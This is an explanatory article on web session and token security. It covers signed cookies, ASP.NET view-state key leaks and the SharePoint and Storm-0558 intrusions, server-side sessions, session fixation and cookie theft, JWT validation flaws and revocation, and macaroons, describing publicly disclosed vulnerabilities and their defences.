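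The purpose of a tag is easier to overlook. A shop might use one key both for login cookies and for links that let a customer view an order without logging in. If the tagged message is only a number, the tag for order 1042 is also valid for user 1042. The server should therefore include a label such as "login" or "order link" in the message, or use a different key for each purpose. According to Saeloun's *Rails Security Best Practices* (2026), in 2019 Rails 6 began to record a purpose inside each cookie, so that a value copied from one cookie would not work in another. The Rails guide also tells developers to derive separate keys for signed and encrypted cookies.

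The tag must also cover an expiry time, which should depend on how much harm someone could do with an old copy. Fu and colleagues thought a day might suit a newspaper and a month might suit a magazine, where the worst outcome is that someone reads for free. No expiry time is short enough for a credit balance, because the customer can reuse an old copy for another purchase within seconds.

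## Stolen and published signing keys

A MAC protects a server only while its key stays secret. The server's safety also depends on what its software does with data that passes the check. Both factors matter for ASP.NET's view state, the page record sent in a hidden form field.

### From page state to running code

The server holds the menus, tables and text boxes on an ASP.NET page in memory as objects, which combine data with the code that acts on it. Before sending the page, the server converts their state into text (serialisation) and writes it into the hidden field. When the user submits the page, the server turns the text back into objects (deserialisation). Two secret machine keys protect the field in between. As Microsoft explains, the server uses the validation key to compute a MAC and, if the site also encrypts the data, the decryption key to encrypt it.

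Deserialisation is riskier than reading a number from a form because the serialised text can specify an object's type as well as its values, and building an object can run code that belongs to its type. In a flexible format, the text can name almost any type installed on the server. A large framework includes types that open files or start other programs, because legitimate applications need them. Whoever writes the text can therefore influence which of this code runs and with what values. The damage can happen while the server is still rebuilding the objects, before the application can check the values.

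A valid tag shows that someone with the key produced the bytes, but they may still be unsafe to deserialise. If a shop tagged only prices and product numbers, a leaked key would let an attacker place false orders, whereas leaked ASP.NET machine keys can let an attacker take control of the whole server.

For years, some sites ran without even the MAC. ASP.NET enabled it by default but let developers turn it off, and some did to avoid installing matching keys on several servers. Old Microsoft guidance had also suggested that sites could sometimes do without it and would run faster. Compass Security's *Disabling Viewstate's MAC* (2014) says its author told Microsoft in September 2012 about a fault that could let an attacker run code on a typical SharePoint server. Microsoft warned customers about the setting in December 2013 and offered an optional patch, but didn't force the change at once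 because so many sites might break.

Nine months later, Microsoft's *Farewell, EnableViewStateMac!* (2014) announced that ASP.NET would no longer let anyone turn the MAC off, and admitted that the old guidance had been wrong about safety and speed. Customers had asked whether they could leave it off if they encrypted the connection, did so only on an administrators' page or ran the site on an internal network, and Microsoft said no in every case. The announcement also warned that anyone with the machine keys "could end up with full administrative control over your web application", and told developers to generate their own keys and keep them off public forums.

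### Keys copied from public documents

By default, an ASP.NET server generates its own machine keys. But when a site runs on several servers, one may send a page and another may receive the submitted form. The second server can check the tag only if it has the same keys, so the administrator writes a fixed set into a configuration file on every machine. Some developers copied those keys from examples in documentation or from other people's published code. The site still works normally for honest visitors, so nothing goes wrong that would reveal the mistake.

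In December 2024 an attacker used one of these public keys to run code on a server and install Godzilla, a toolkit for controlling compromised machines. Microsoft described the intrusion in February 2025 and said it had since identified more than 3,000 publicly disclosed keys that could be used in the same kind of attack. This is the number of keys, not of vulnerable sites, and Microsoft had seen only limited malicious activity. Many earlier attacks had used stolen keys, which criminals often sold on dark web forums. Microsoft thought the public keys might be a greater risk because they were in several code repositories and developers could have copied them unchanged. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, but if a site uses a published key, an attacker can find it by trying the few thousand on the list.

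Microsoft removed the few samples that came from its own documentation. It also published hashes of the known keys so that administrators could check their own keys against them without Microsoft republishing the keys.

Site owners who find their key on the list have to replace it, but a new key won't remove anything an intruder has already used the old one to install. Microsoft advised a full investigation of any web-facing server with a published key, and said that owners should strongly consider wiping the server and reinstalling its software offline.

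Later that year, a published sample key led to another intrusion. Sitecore, which makes website management software, had printed the key in installation guides from 2017 and earlier, and some customers had used it on live servers. *ViewState Deserialization Zero-Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products (CVE-2025-53690)* (Joven, Fleischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which investigators at the security company Mandiant interrupted. By then the attacker had copied the site's configuration files, taken over administrator accounts and moved on to other machines in the organisation.

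The Hacker News' *Critical Sitecore Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 and reports that US federal agencies had until 25 September to update. Sitecore told Joven and colleagues that its updated deployments automatically generate a unique key. This is a better fix than a warning in the guide because it also protects customers who don't read the warning.

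### The SharePoint attacks

Many organisations run SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents internally, on their own servers, where it uses ASP.NET and its machine keys. In July 2025 attackers broke into these servers through other flaws and stole the keys.

Microsoft found attempts to exploit the SharePoint flaws from as early as 7 July. Its *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The third group began deploying ransomware on 18 July. The attackers installed a script that read a server's machine keys and sent them back. Microsoft's regular July update had only partly fixed the flaws, so the company issued complete fixes on 20 and 21 July, according to its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). The flaws did not affect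 SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs for its customers.

Eye Security, a Dutch security company, scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July. Its report, *SharePoint Attacks* (2025), lists 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries. Government bodies accounted for 30% of the infections and education for 13%. The number of infected systems kept rising after Microsoft released its emergency fixes. Eye Security suggested that many organisations had not yet installed the fixes, or that attackers already inside had secured their access.

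Stealing the keys was one way for an attacker to keep that access. An update fixes the program but does not change the keys, so someone who had copied them beforehand could still sign malicious view state that an updated server would accept. Microsoft therefore called it critical to change the keys after installing the update and then restart the web server.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), which told administrators to change the keys, install the update and change the keys again. The first change invalidates any keys an attacker already holds, and the second replaces any stolen before the update is installed. CISA also warned that malicious modules could obtain the keys, and would load again after the restart unless someone removed them from the server's configuration.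 That August, CISA (2025) analysed six files from the attacks, one of which was a program for stealing cryptographic keys.

Microsoft has also automated the replacement of SharePoint's machine keys. According to Microsoft's *Improved ASP.NET view state security and key management*, the feature was added to the Subscription Edition in version 25H1 and to the 2016 and 2019 editions in a September 2025 update. By default, it replaces the keys every Sunday. The Subscription Edition also encrypts the keys in its configuration files, so an attacker who copies those files can't read the keys. But the server has to decrypt the keys to use them, and malicious code running on it may be able to obtain them then.

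The thefts continued in 2026. On 14 July, CISA (2026) warned that attackers were using three newer flaws to enter SharePoint servers and steal machine keys. This time it told administrators to find and remove any key-stealing software before changing the keys, since otherwise the attacker could take the new ones. Microsoft patched another flaw the same day, and within six days the security company watchTowr saw attackers trying to use it to extract keys, as The Stack's *You had six days to patch the latest SharePoint flaw* reports. Weekly rotation limits how long a copied key stays useful, but it doesn't help much against an intruder who can read each new key.

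### One key for almost any mailbox

In the ASP.NET cases, each stolen key worked for one site, or for the sites that had copied it. In 2023, attackers used a single Microsoft key to access mailboxes across many organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, gives the fullest public account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, a separate identity system gives them a digitally signed token that identifies them. The mail service accepts the token if the signature is valid, much as a site accepts a login cookie with a valid MAC. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing these tokens. With that key, the group could make tokens for other people without their passwords.

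In May and June 2023, the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft believed the group had chosen to limit the intrusion, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection.

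The key should not have worked on the government accounts. Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for organisations, and this was a consumer key. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the active keys of both systems, but it hadn't adequately updated its software libraries to distinguish consumer keys from organisational ones. The mail service checked that a listed key had signed the token, but not whether that key was valid for the account.

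The key was also overdue for retirement, which Microsoft had planned for March 2021 but postponed. Staff changed the consumer system's keys by hand, and did so infrequently, until Microsoft stopped the changes altogether in 2021 after one contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

Microsoft also did not check incoming tokens against a record of those it had issued, which would have exposed the forged tokens because its identity system had never produced them. The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, using an alert its staff had written and detailed logs that Microsoft sold as part of a premium licence.

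Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later acknowledged to the Board that it had found no dump containing the key, but it didn't correct its public statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board considered this far worse than a theft with a known cause, because Microsoft couldn't be sure it had fixed the weakness that allowed the theft.

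### Limiting the damage from a lost key

The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued changing keys by hand, finished automating the changes or set up alerts for ageing keys. It recommended frequent automatic rotation, for example once a month. Rotation has risks, as the 2021 outage showed. In a group of SharePoint servers, users' sessions fail if some servers don't receive the new keys. A server can reduce the disruption of a routine change by using the new key for all new tags while still accepting the old key until the data it protects has expired. After a theft, the server has to reject the old key immediately, even though honest users will lose their logins or half-finished forms.

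Rotating a key is of little use if the key is easy to copy. A hardware security module keeps a key inside the device and computes tags or signatures on request. An intruder on a server connected to the module may be able to request signatures during the intrusion, but can't take the key and use it later. The Board noted that these modules may not handle the volume of requests at some very large services. For those cases, it recommended at least keeping keys on isolated systems that release them as little as possible.

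Each key should also give access to as little as possible. Oracle's cloud service gives each customer a separate key pair, so a key stolen from one customer doesn't expose the others. Amazon's derives signing keys with a narrow scope for its customers' requests, and each signature authorises only one action. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and organisations, but the separation failed because the mail service didn't enforce it. Software that checks a tag or signature has to accept only the keys that are valid for that task. The Board recommended that a provider use the same checking library in all its services so that they apply the same rules.

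Google chose to record credentials as it issues them wherever possible. Each credential has a unique identifier in a database, and Google can reject any credential whose identifier is missing from the database, even if its signature is valid. This gives up some of the convenience of client-held state, because the server has to look up each credential. It also doesn't work for outside services that rely on Google's logins but have no access to its database.

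Besides protecting the key, developers can use a parser that produces only plain values such as text, numbers and lists. If the data format has no way to name a type of object, the sender can't choose which types the server builds, and a stolen key no longer leads directly to running code through the parser. An attacker with the key could still change a price or a username, so the MAC remains necessary and the application still has to check the values. The same precaution applies to other software that rebuilds objects from stored data, including some programs that save and reload the progress of AI agents.

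## Sessions kept on the server

A server can keep the session state itself and give the browser only a random session identifier. The browser returns the identifier with each request, usually in a cookie, and the server uses it to find its own record of the session. This design doesn't need a signing key, which an attacker could steal.

### From creation to logout

When a customer first opens the lamp shop's website, the server generates an identifier, creates an empty record under it and sends the identifier to the browser. When the customer adds a lamp to the basket, the server uses the identifier sent with the request to find the record and adds the lamp to it. Once the customer logs in, the server also stores their identity in the record. From then on, the identifier works as a temporary password, as *Session Fixation Vulnerability in Web-based Applications* (Kolšek, 2002) points out.

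The session identifier should be meaningless. OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet* advises sites to keep usernames, access rights and any other meaningful data on the server, so that nobody can learn anything by decoding the cookie.

The server also decides when the session ends. An idle timeout ends it after a period without requests, but anyone holding the identifier can prevent that by sending occasional requests. An absolute timeout ends the session at a fixed age regardless of activity, which limits how long a stolen identifier works.

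At logout, the server has to delete its session record as well as the browser's cookie, or a copied identifier will keep working. Kolšek also recommends that logging out end any older sessions the user has forgotten about.

### Why nobody can guess a 128-bit identifier

An attacker without an identifier could try random ones until the server accepts one. Suppose identifiers have *B* random bits, *S* sessions are active and the attacker makes *A* guesses per second. There are 2ᴮ possible identifiers, so each guess succeeds with probability *S*/2ᴮ. On average the attacker needs 2ᴮ/*S* guesses, which take 2ᴮ/(*A* × *S*) seconds.

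The first two rows below use scenarios from *Insufficient Session ID Length*, a page by Karnes on OWASP's website. The other rows apply the same formula to 128 bits.

| Random bits | Active sessions | Guesses per second | Average time to a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 64 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 585 years |
| 128 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10²² years |
| 128 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 11 trillion years |

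The traffic assumed in the last row is far more than a shop could handle, and the attacker can't avoid this limit by working offline, because only the server can check a guess.

Karnes considers 64 random bits enough for a session identifier. The cheat sheet calls for at least 128 bits but estimates that only half that length is unpredictable, which gives the same 64 bits with a margin for imperfect generators.

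### What server storage solves and what it costs

A customer can't edit the basket or the username, because the server stores them. Replaying an old cookie from the same session fails too, because it holds the same identifier and the server looks up the current credit balance.

Storing the session on the server also means that its state doesn't have to fit in a cookie. Under the 2011 cookie standard, browsers should support cookies of at least 4,096 bytes. A long order history would soon fill a cookie of that size, but an identifier takes only a few dozen characters.

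The server can also end one session immediately, which the MIT cookie scheme didn't allow. According to security guidance from UT Austin, the standard server-side session is far more secure than storing encrypted data in a cookie, which is very difficult to get right.

In return, the site gives up the advantages that Fielding saw in stateless servers. If it runs on several machines, they all need access to the same records, so most requests involve a lookup in a shared store. The store keeps each visitor's session record, even after the visitor has left, until the server deletes it.

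Those records often contain personal data. The cheat sheet's examples include the user's network address, email address, account number and last login. The site has to protect this data for as long as it keeps it, and OWASP calls for encryption if the records include details such as credit card numbers. A thief who can read the session identifiers in the store may also be able to take over every active session.

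If the store fails, the site can't recognise its customers, even if its web servers are still running, because a server has to look up each session identifier in the store. It could check a signed cookie using only its key. Kolšek notes that restarting a web server can destroy all its active sessions. Keeping copies of the store on several machines makes an outage less likely, but a copy that lags behind may return an old basket or accept a session that another machine has just ended.

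### Predictable identifiers

Storing state on the server protects its content, so attackers target the pointer to it. They can guess the pointer, choose it in advance, steal it or use it to reach somebody else's data.

An attacker can guess session identifiers when the server makes them from something other than random bits, such as the time or a user's account number. The bookseller FatBrain used a simple counter.

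A long identifier can have the same weakness. Karnes gives the example of a 16-digit hexadecimal identifier whose first eight digits never change. It is 64 bits long, but only 32 of those bits are random, and an attacker could guess them in minutes on the site in the table's first row.

A cryptographic random number generator makes session identifiers hard to guess. OWASP recommends using up-to-date versions of the session software built into established web frameworks rather than home-made software. ASP.NET, for example, writes its identifiers as 24 characters from a set of 32, which can hold 120 random bits.

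### Session fixation

Kolšek's paper describes session fixation, an attack that works even if identifiers are perfectly random and the connection is encrypted. The attacker gets a victim's browser to use an identifier the attacker already knows. If the server keeps that identifier when the victim logs in, the attacker can use it to access the victim's account without having to steal anything.

Some servers made the attack easier by accepting any identifier a browser sent and creating a session under it. Kolšek named PHP and Macromedia's JRun as examples. Other servers accepted only identifiers they had generated, but an attacker could obtain one by visiting the site.

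Kolšek, who worked at the security company ACROS, wrote that the company had found the flaw in almost every web system it had come across, including prominent online banks, but didn't name them. In 2007 Kolšek added a credit to Jeff Jancula of the bank First Union, who had described the idea on a mailing list in August 2001.

The application can fix this by ignoring whatever identifier the browser sends at login and creating a new session with a new identifier. OWASP's *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities* extends the rule to every change in a session's privileges and says frameworks should discard the old identifier. A shop can copy the basket into the new session so that customers don't lose it when they log in.

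### Theft on the network

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free extension for the Firefox browser. On an open wireless network, it displayed the names and photos of nearby people using certain popular websites and let its user enter their accounts. codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), the post announcing it, explains that sites commonly encrypted the login but not the pages that followed. This protected the password, but the browser then sent the session cookie unencrypted with every request. SprintPCS had made a similar mistake nine years earlier.

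Butler wanted to force sites to fix a problem that experts had discussed for years. According to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*, people downloaded the extension more than 339,000 times within days. Butler and a research partner, Ian Gallagher, argued that the fault lay with websites that didn't support encryption rather than with open wireless networks.

The fix is to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, for the whole session. The site should also mark its cookie as "Secure" so that the browser sends it only over encrypted connections. OWASP warns that without this mark, an attacker who can alter network traffic may be able to make the browser reveal the cookie, even if the site accepts only HTTPS.

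Most of the web has since moved to HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which progress largely stopped. The remaining visits still matter because an attacker may need only one unencrypted connection.

Chrome used to label unencrypted pages "Not Secure", but users could overlook the label, and it appeared only after the browser had connected. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that in October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission by default before making an unencrypted connection. In Google's earlier trial, which covered public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

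### Theft from servers and devices

HTTPS protects a session identifier only in transit. In 2023, attackers stole valid session cookies from the memory of Citrix NetScaler appliances, which organisations use to provide remote access to their systems. They exploited a flaw, known as Citrix Bleed, that made vulnerable appliances return parts of their memory to outsiders.

CISA's *#StopRansomware*, a November 2023 joint advisory with the FBI and Australian authorities, describes how affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group used these cookies. They needed no password or second login step, such as a code from a phone, because the real user had already logged in. Boeing found that they had entered its parts and distribution business this way. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw since at least August, two months before Citrix disclosed it.

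Updating the appliance stopped the leak but did not end sessions whose cookies had already leaked. HC3 (2023), the US health department's cybersecurity centre, therefore urged organisations to upgrade and listed commands for ending all active sessions. Ending the sessions makes the stolen cookies useless. Recovering from a stolen signing key is harder, because an attacker could have used it to forge logins.

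Identifiers can also leak through files that people share. Okta, which handles logins for other organisations, sometimes received recordings of browser traffic from customers seeking technical support, and some contained session tokens. Security Affairs' *Okta reveals additional attackers’ activities in October 2023 Breach* quotes Okta's finding that an intruder accessed support files associated with 134 customers and used tokens from them to take over the sessions of five. The token used at Cloudflare came from a support ticket that an employee had opened. Cloudflare contained the intrusion before the attacker could reach customer data. Removing cookies from a recording before sending it would prevent this kind of leak, and ending the session afterwards would make any leaked token useless.

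Malware on a user's computer is harder to stop. A site can mark a cookie "HttpOnly" so that scripts on a web page can't read it, but malware can read the browser's files and memory directly. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent malware from stealing cookies on any operating system. Google instead aims to make a stolen cookie useless on another machine.

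Under this scheme, the browser creates a key pair for each session in the computer's security chip. The server gets the public key, and the private key can't leave the chip. The server issues short-lived cookies, and to get the next one, the browser must prove that it has the private key. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can therefore use it only until it expires. Malware that stays on the victim's computer may still be able to misuse the session from there.

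Ackerman and colleagues report that session theft fell significantly among protected sessions, but give no figure. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature became generally available in Chrome on Windows in May 2026 and on by default for users of Google's workplace services.

### Identifiers for somebody else's data

A request often contains both a session identifier, which shows who sent it, and another identifier, such as an order number, which specifies what they want. A server may verify the session and then return the requested order without checking that it belongs to that customer. A customer logged in to their own account can then read a stranger's order by changing the order number.

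OWASP calls this broken object-level authorisation. *Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA)*, an engineering guide, notes that OWASP ranked it the top API security risk in 2019 and 2023, and cites a 2018 case at the US Postal Service. The Japanese translation of OWASP's own entry, *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, says the flaw is common because the server usually doesn't keep full track of the client's state and relies on identifiers in the request to decide which objects to open.

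Moving an order's details onto the server doesn't prevent this, since the client still chooses which order to act on. The server has to check on every request that this user may perform this action on this object. Sometimes the server can avoid giving the client a choice, as on a "my account" page, where it can take the account number from the session record and ignore any number in the request.

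*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, an English summary of OWASP's entry, also recommends random object identifiers, which are harder to guess than consecutive numbers. But they may still appear in shared links, emails or logs, and an order number, unlike a session identifier, isn't meant to be secret. The server therefore still needs to check that the user owns the requested object. The same applies to conversations that a model provider stores and to sessions in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

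## Signed tokens passed between services

A server-side session works only if every machine that handles a request can reach the session store. This becomes awkward when the lamp shop splits its website into separate services for logins, orders and returns. If another company makes the deliveries, the shop may not want to give it access to the session store.

A self-contained token avoids the need for the shared store. The login service writes a short statement of who the customer is and how long the statement is valid, signs it and gives it to the customer's browser. The browser sends this token to the other services, which can check the signature without contacting the login service.

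Tokens also let one company's service act for a user at another's. *Macaroons*, a paper on web credentials by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), describes how users had often handed over their passwords for this, for example so that LinkedIn could fill in an address book. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol, the service acting for the user gets a token with limited access instead.

### The parts of a JSON Web Token

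OAuth doesn't prescribe a token format, but many services use the JSON Web Token, or JWT. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) is the IETF standard that defines the format. A signed JWT has three parts, separated by periods. The header names the algorithm that protects the token. The claims are statements, each with a name and a value. The signature, either a MAC or a public-key signature, covers the header and the claims.

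In the standard's example, the header names HMAC with the hash function SHA-256. The claims give the issuer as "joe", set an expiry time of 1300819380 (18:43 GMT on 22 March 2011) and state that the holder is an administrator. Each part is encoded in base64url, which uses only characters that are safe in a web address. Anyone who has the token can read the claims, because base64url isn't encryption. The standard also defines an encrypted form.

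A token from the lamp shop's login service might contain these claims:

| Claim | Value | What the orders service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's login service | Check that the signing key belongs to this issuer |
| Subject (`sub`) | Customer 1042 | Check that this is a valid customer of the shop |
| Audience (`aud`) | The orders service | Reject the token if the audience is another service |
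| Expiry time (`exp`) | 15 minutes after login | Reject the token from that time on |
| Token ID (`jti`) | A unique string | Record it, if the token must work only once |

The audience claim matters because any service that receives a token could pass it on. Suppose a customer's app sends the delivery company a token so the company can look up an address. If the token has no audience, a dishonest employee there could send it to the orders service and act as the customer. The signature would be valid because the login service issued the token. The issuer check stops a service from accepting a genuine key for tokens that the key's owner has no right to issue. Microsoft's mail service made a similar error in 2023, when it accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for organisations' accounts.

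The standard makes all five claims optional and lets each application decide which to require. Software must ignore any claim it doesn't understand unless the application requires otherwise. So if a developer forgets to require an audience claim, the system still works normally for honest users.

A library may skip a check that the developer has turned on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25537* (2026) describes how the jsonwebtoken library treated a malformed time claim as if it were missing. If the developer had turned on the time check but had not also marked the claim as required, the library skipped the check.

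### Shared keys and public keys

If several services share an HMAC key to check login tokens, each can also forge a token for any customer, because the same key both creates and checks the MAC. An intruder who breaks into any of them can do the same. With public-key signatures such as RSA, only the login service holds the signing key, and the others check tokens with its public key.

RSA signatures take more computing time than HMACs. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds to compute an HMAC on a short message, 458 to create an RSA signature and 27 to verify one. However, the login service signs each token only once, while other services may verify it many times.

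HMAC's security also depends on a random key, but some developers have used a memorable password instead. Anyone with a single token can then try likely passwords on their own computer until one produces the right tag. The site can't slow these guesses down the way it can slow guesses at a session identifier.

### Checks chosen by the message

In early 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean found the same two flaws in many JWT libraries. Spilman's *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)* (2015), a message to the oss-sec mailing list, dates McLean's second write-up to 31 March, about a month after the first. McLean's *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* (2015) explains that both flaws came from the way the libraries used the token's header.

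The first involved unsigned tokens, which the JWT standards allow when something else already protects the data. The header marks these tokens as unsigned. Some libraries accepted this and reported the tokens as verified, even when the application had supplied a key. On some systems, anyone could therefore write a token for any account.

The second flaw was a confusion between public and secret keys. A typical library had one verification function, which took a token and a key and read the algorithm from the token's header. An application that expected RSA signatures passed its public key to this function. If the header specified HMAC instead, the function used the public key as the HMAC secret key, so anyone who knew the public key could forge tokens.

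The library mistakenly used the token's header to choose how to check the token before it had verified the header. RSA and HMAC both worked as designed. Early web shops had made a similar mistake when they used the browser's Referer header to decide whether to trust the price the browser sent.

Most libraries soon added a rule that rejected unsigned tokens if the application had supplied a key. McLean welcomed the rule but noted that attackers still controlled the choice of algorithm. McLean proposed that the application tell the library which algorithm to expect. A server that supported several algorithms could use a separate key for each, and the token could include a key ID. The server would look up both the key and its algorithm from that ID, so the sender could not make it use a key with the wrong algorithm. McLean also proposed phasing out the header's algorithm field.

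### RFC 8725 and the cases since

The IETF kept the field but set rules for its use. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) requires libraries to let an application list the algorithms it accepts and never to use any others, so the application decides how to check a token. Each key must also work with exactly one algorithm, and the library must check this each time it uses the key, which stops it from using a public key as a secret.

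On 24 August 2026 the IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, approved a revision of the earlier rules. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026) keep those rules and add several based on newer attacks. Some libraries had blocked the algorithm name that marks a token as unsigned, but accepted the same name with different capitalisation. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones therefore recommend listing permitted algorithms rather than forbidden ones, since nobody can anticipate every unsafe or misspelled value.

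Other additions deal with software that treated successful decryption as proof of a valid signature. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so decrypting it doesn't show who sent it. Others deal with software that verified a token in one format and then read its claims as if the token were in another, much as WordPress had tagged bytes that could be read in two ways. The revision also warns about header fields that give a web address for the checking key. If a server fetches keys from any address in a token, an attacker may be able to trick it into requesting data from its own internal network.

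Developers have kept making the 2015 mistakes. *JOSE* (Madden, 2026), a draft named after the family of standards that JWTs belong to, cites a website listing 17 public reports of software wrongly accepting unsigned tokens. Of the ten cases the draft names, two have a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The draft would deprecate unsigned tokens, require applications to disable them by default and forbid new specifications from allowing them.

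In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-88q6-jcjg-hvmw* (2026) reported that the jose-swift library accepted any token whose header marked it as unsigned. NVD's *CVE-2026-28802 Detail* (2026) describes the same fault in Authlib, a Python library. Version 1.6.5 introduced the fault, so an application could become vulnerable just by upgrading Authlib. Version 1.6.7 fixed it.

In May, two libraries had flaws that allowed RSA keys to be used as HMAC keys. LibJWT could accept an RSA key for an HMAC check if the key's description did not name an algorithm, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44699* (2026). An attacker could then forge a token without knowing any secret. PyJWT could use an issuer's public key as an HMAC secret in applications that allowed both kinds of algorithm, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48526* (2026). The security company ZeroPath traces this flaw to an incomplete fix in 2022, which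 covered only two of the formats in which applications store keys. Restricting each key to one algorithm would have covered every format.

### Ending a token before it expires

A service that checks only the signature and the claims can't detect that a customer has logged out or that the shop has closed an account. Like the MIT login cookie, the token remains valid until it expires or the shop replaces the signing key, which invalidates everyone's tokens.

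The simplest way to limit the damage is a short lifetime. OAuth commonly uses two tokens. A short-lived access token goes to the services that hold the data, and a long-lived refresh token lets the app get a new access token when the old one expires. If the login service stops accepting the refresh token, access ends when the current access token does. Shorter lifetimes mean more frequent renewals, shown here for 100,000 active users:

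| Lifetime of an access token | Longest time a stolen one works | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 hours | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 111 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 1,667 |

At 458 microseconds per RSA signature, even the signing load in the last row would use only about three-quarters of one processor core, so signing is not the main obstacle. But every user would lose access if the login service failed for more than a minute. The JWT standard also lets services accept a token for a short time after it expires, usually no more than a few minutes, in case their clocks disagree. With two minutes of leeway, a one-minute token works for three minutes.

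An issuer can cancel a single token before it expires by adding the token's ID to a deny list, which services check before accepting a token. An ID can come off the list once its token has expired, so the list is usually much smaller than a store of every session. However, the services again depend on shared state. A service that keeps its own copy of the list will accept a cancelled token until the next update, and one that can't get the list must either reject tokens or accept them without checking.

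The IETF is still standardising this kind of revocation. In June 2026 the IESG approved a common format for publishing the status of tokens, described in *Token Status List (TSL)* (Bormann, 2026). *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool to send a login service a request to cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login.

A third approach applies the idea behind Google's device-bound cookies to every request, not only to renewals. The issuer puts the device's public key in the token, and the sender must prove with each request that it has the matching private key. The proof should cover the request or something else that changes each time. Otherwise, a thief could copy the proof along with the token.

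Binding a token to a key prevents a thief from using it elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a legitimate holder who should lose access. A dismissed employee still has both the token and the key, so the shop also needs short token lifetimes or a deny list.

### Macaroons

The holder of a JWT can't narrow its powers, because any change invalidates the signature. Suppose the shop has a token for a customer's whole photo archive at a storage service and wants to let a printing company read only a few pictures. It could fetch those pictures and pass them on, or ask the storage service for a more limited token. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons so that the shop could make the limited token itself.

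A macaroon begins with an identifier that tells the issuing service which secret key it used. The holder can add restrictions, which the paper calls caveats. The issuer computes the first tag from its secret key *K* and the identifier *id*. Each new tag uses the previous tag as its key:

*t*₀ = MAC(*K*, *id*)

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *n*

Here *c*ᵢ is the *i*th restriction. The macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the last tag, *t*ₙ. To add another restriction, the holder uses *t*ₙ as a key to compute *t*ₙ₊₁, then passes on the longer macaroon without *t*ₙ.

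The paper's example is a storage service that divides its data into numbered chunks. It shows only the beginning and end of each tag:

| Macaroon | What it permits | How its tag is made |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Any operation on any chunk | HMAC(*K*, *id*) = 90…fc |
| After one restriction | Any operation on chunks 100 to 500 | HMAC(90…fc, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") = f5…30 |
| After two restrictions | Reading chunks 100 to 500 | HMAC(f5…30, "operation == read") = 0a…9f |

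Someone who receives only the third macaroon can't remove "operation == read", because they would need the earlier tag f5…30, which they can't compute from 0a…9f. Deleting the first restriction or swapping the two would also change the final tag. The recipient can still add a third restriction, such as an expiry time, by using 0a…9f as the key.

When the macaroon comes back, the storage service starts from *K* and recomputes each tag in turn. It accepts the request only if the last tag matches and every restriction is satisfied. If two holders have added different expiry times, the earlier one applies. The service refuses the request if it doesn't recognize a restriction, whereas JWT software normally ignores unfamiliar claims.

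Flickr's API was vulnerable because outsiders could append data to a signed request. Macaroons deliberately allow appending, which is safe because an addition can only reduce what the token permits. A browser could restrict its own cookie before sending it, for example to one network address and the next few seconds, so a stolen copy would be of little use.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service. In another of the paper's examples, the owner of a private image emails a link that works only for members of a group at an unrelated site. The restriction contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the group's site and one for the image's site. After the group's site confirms that the visitor is a member, it uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the image's site can check with its copy of the key.

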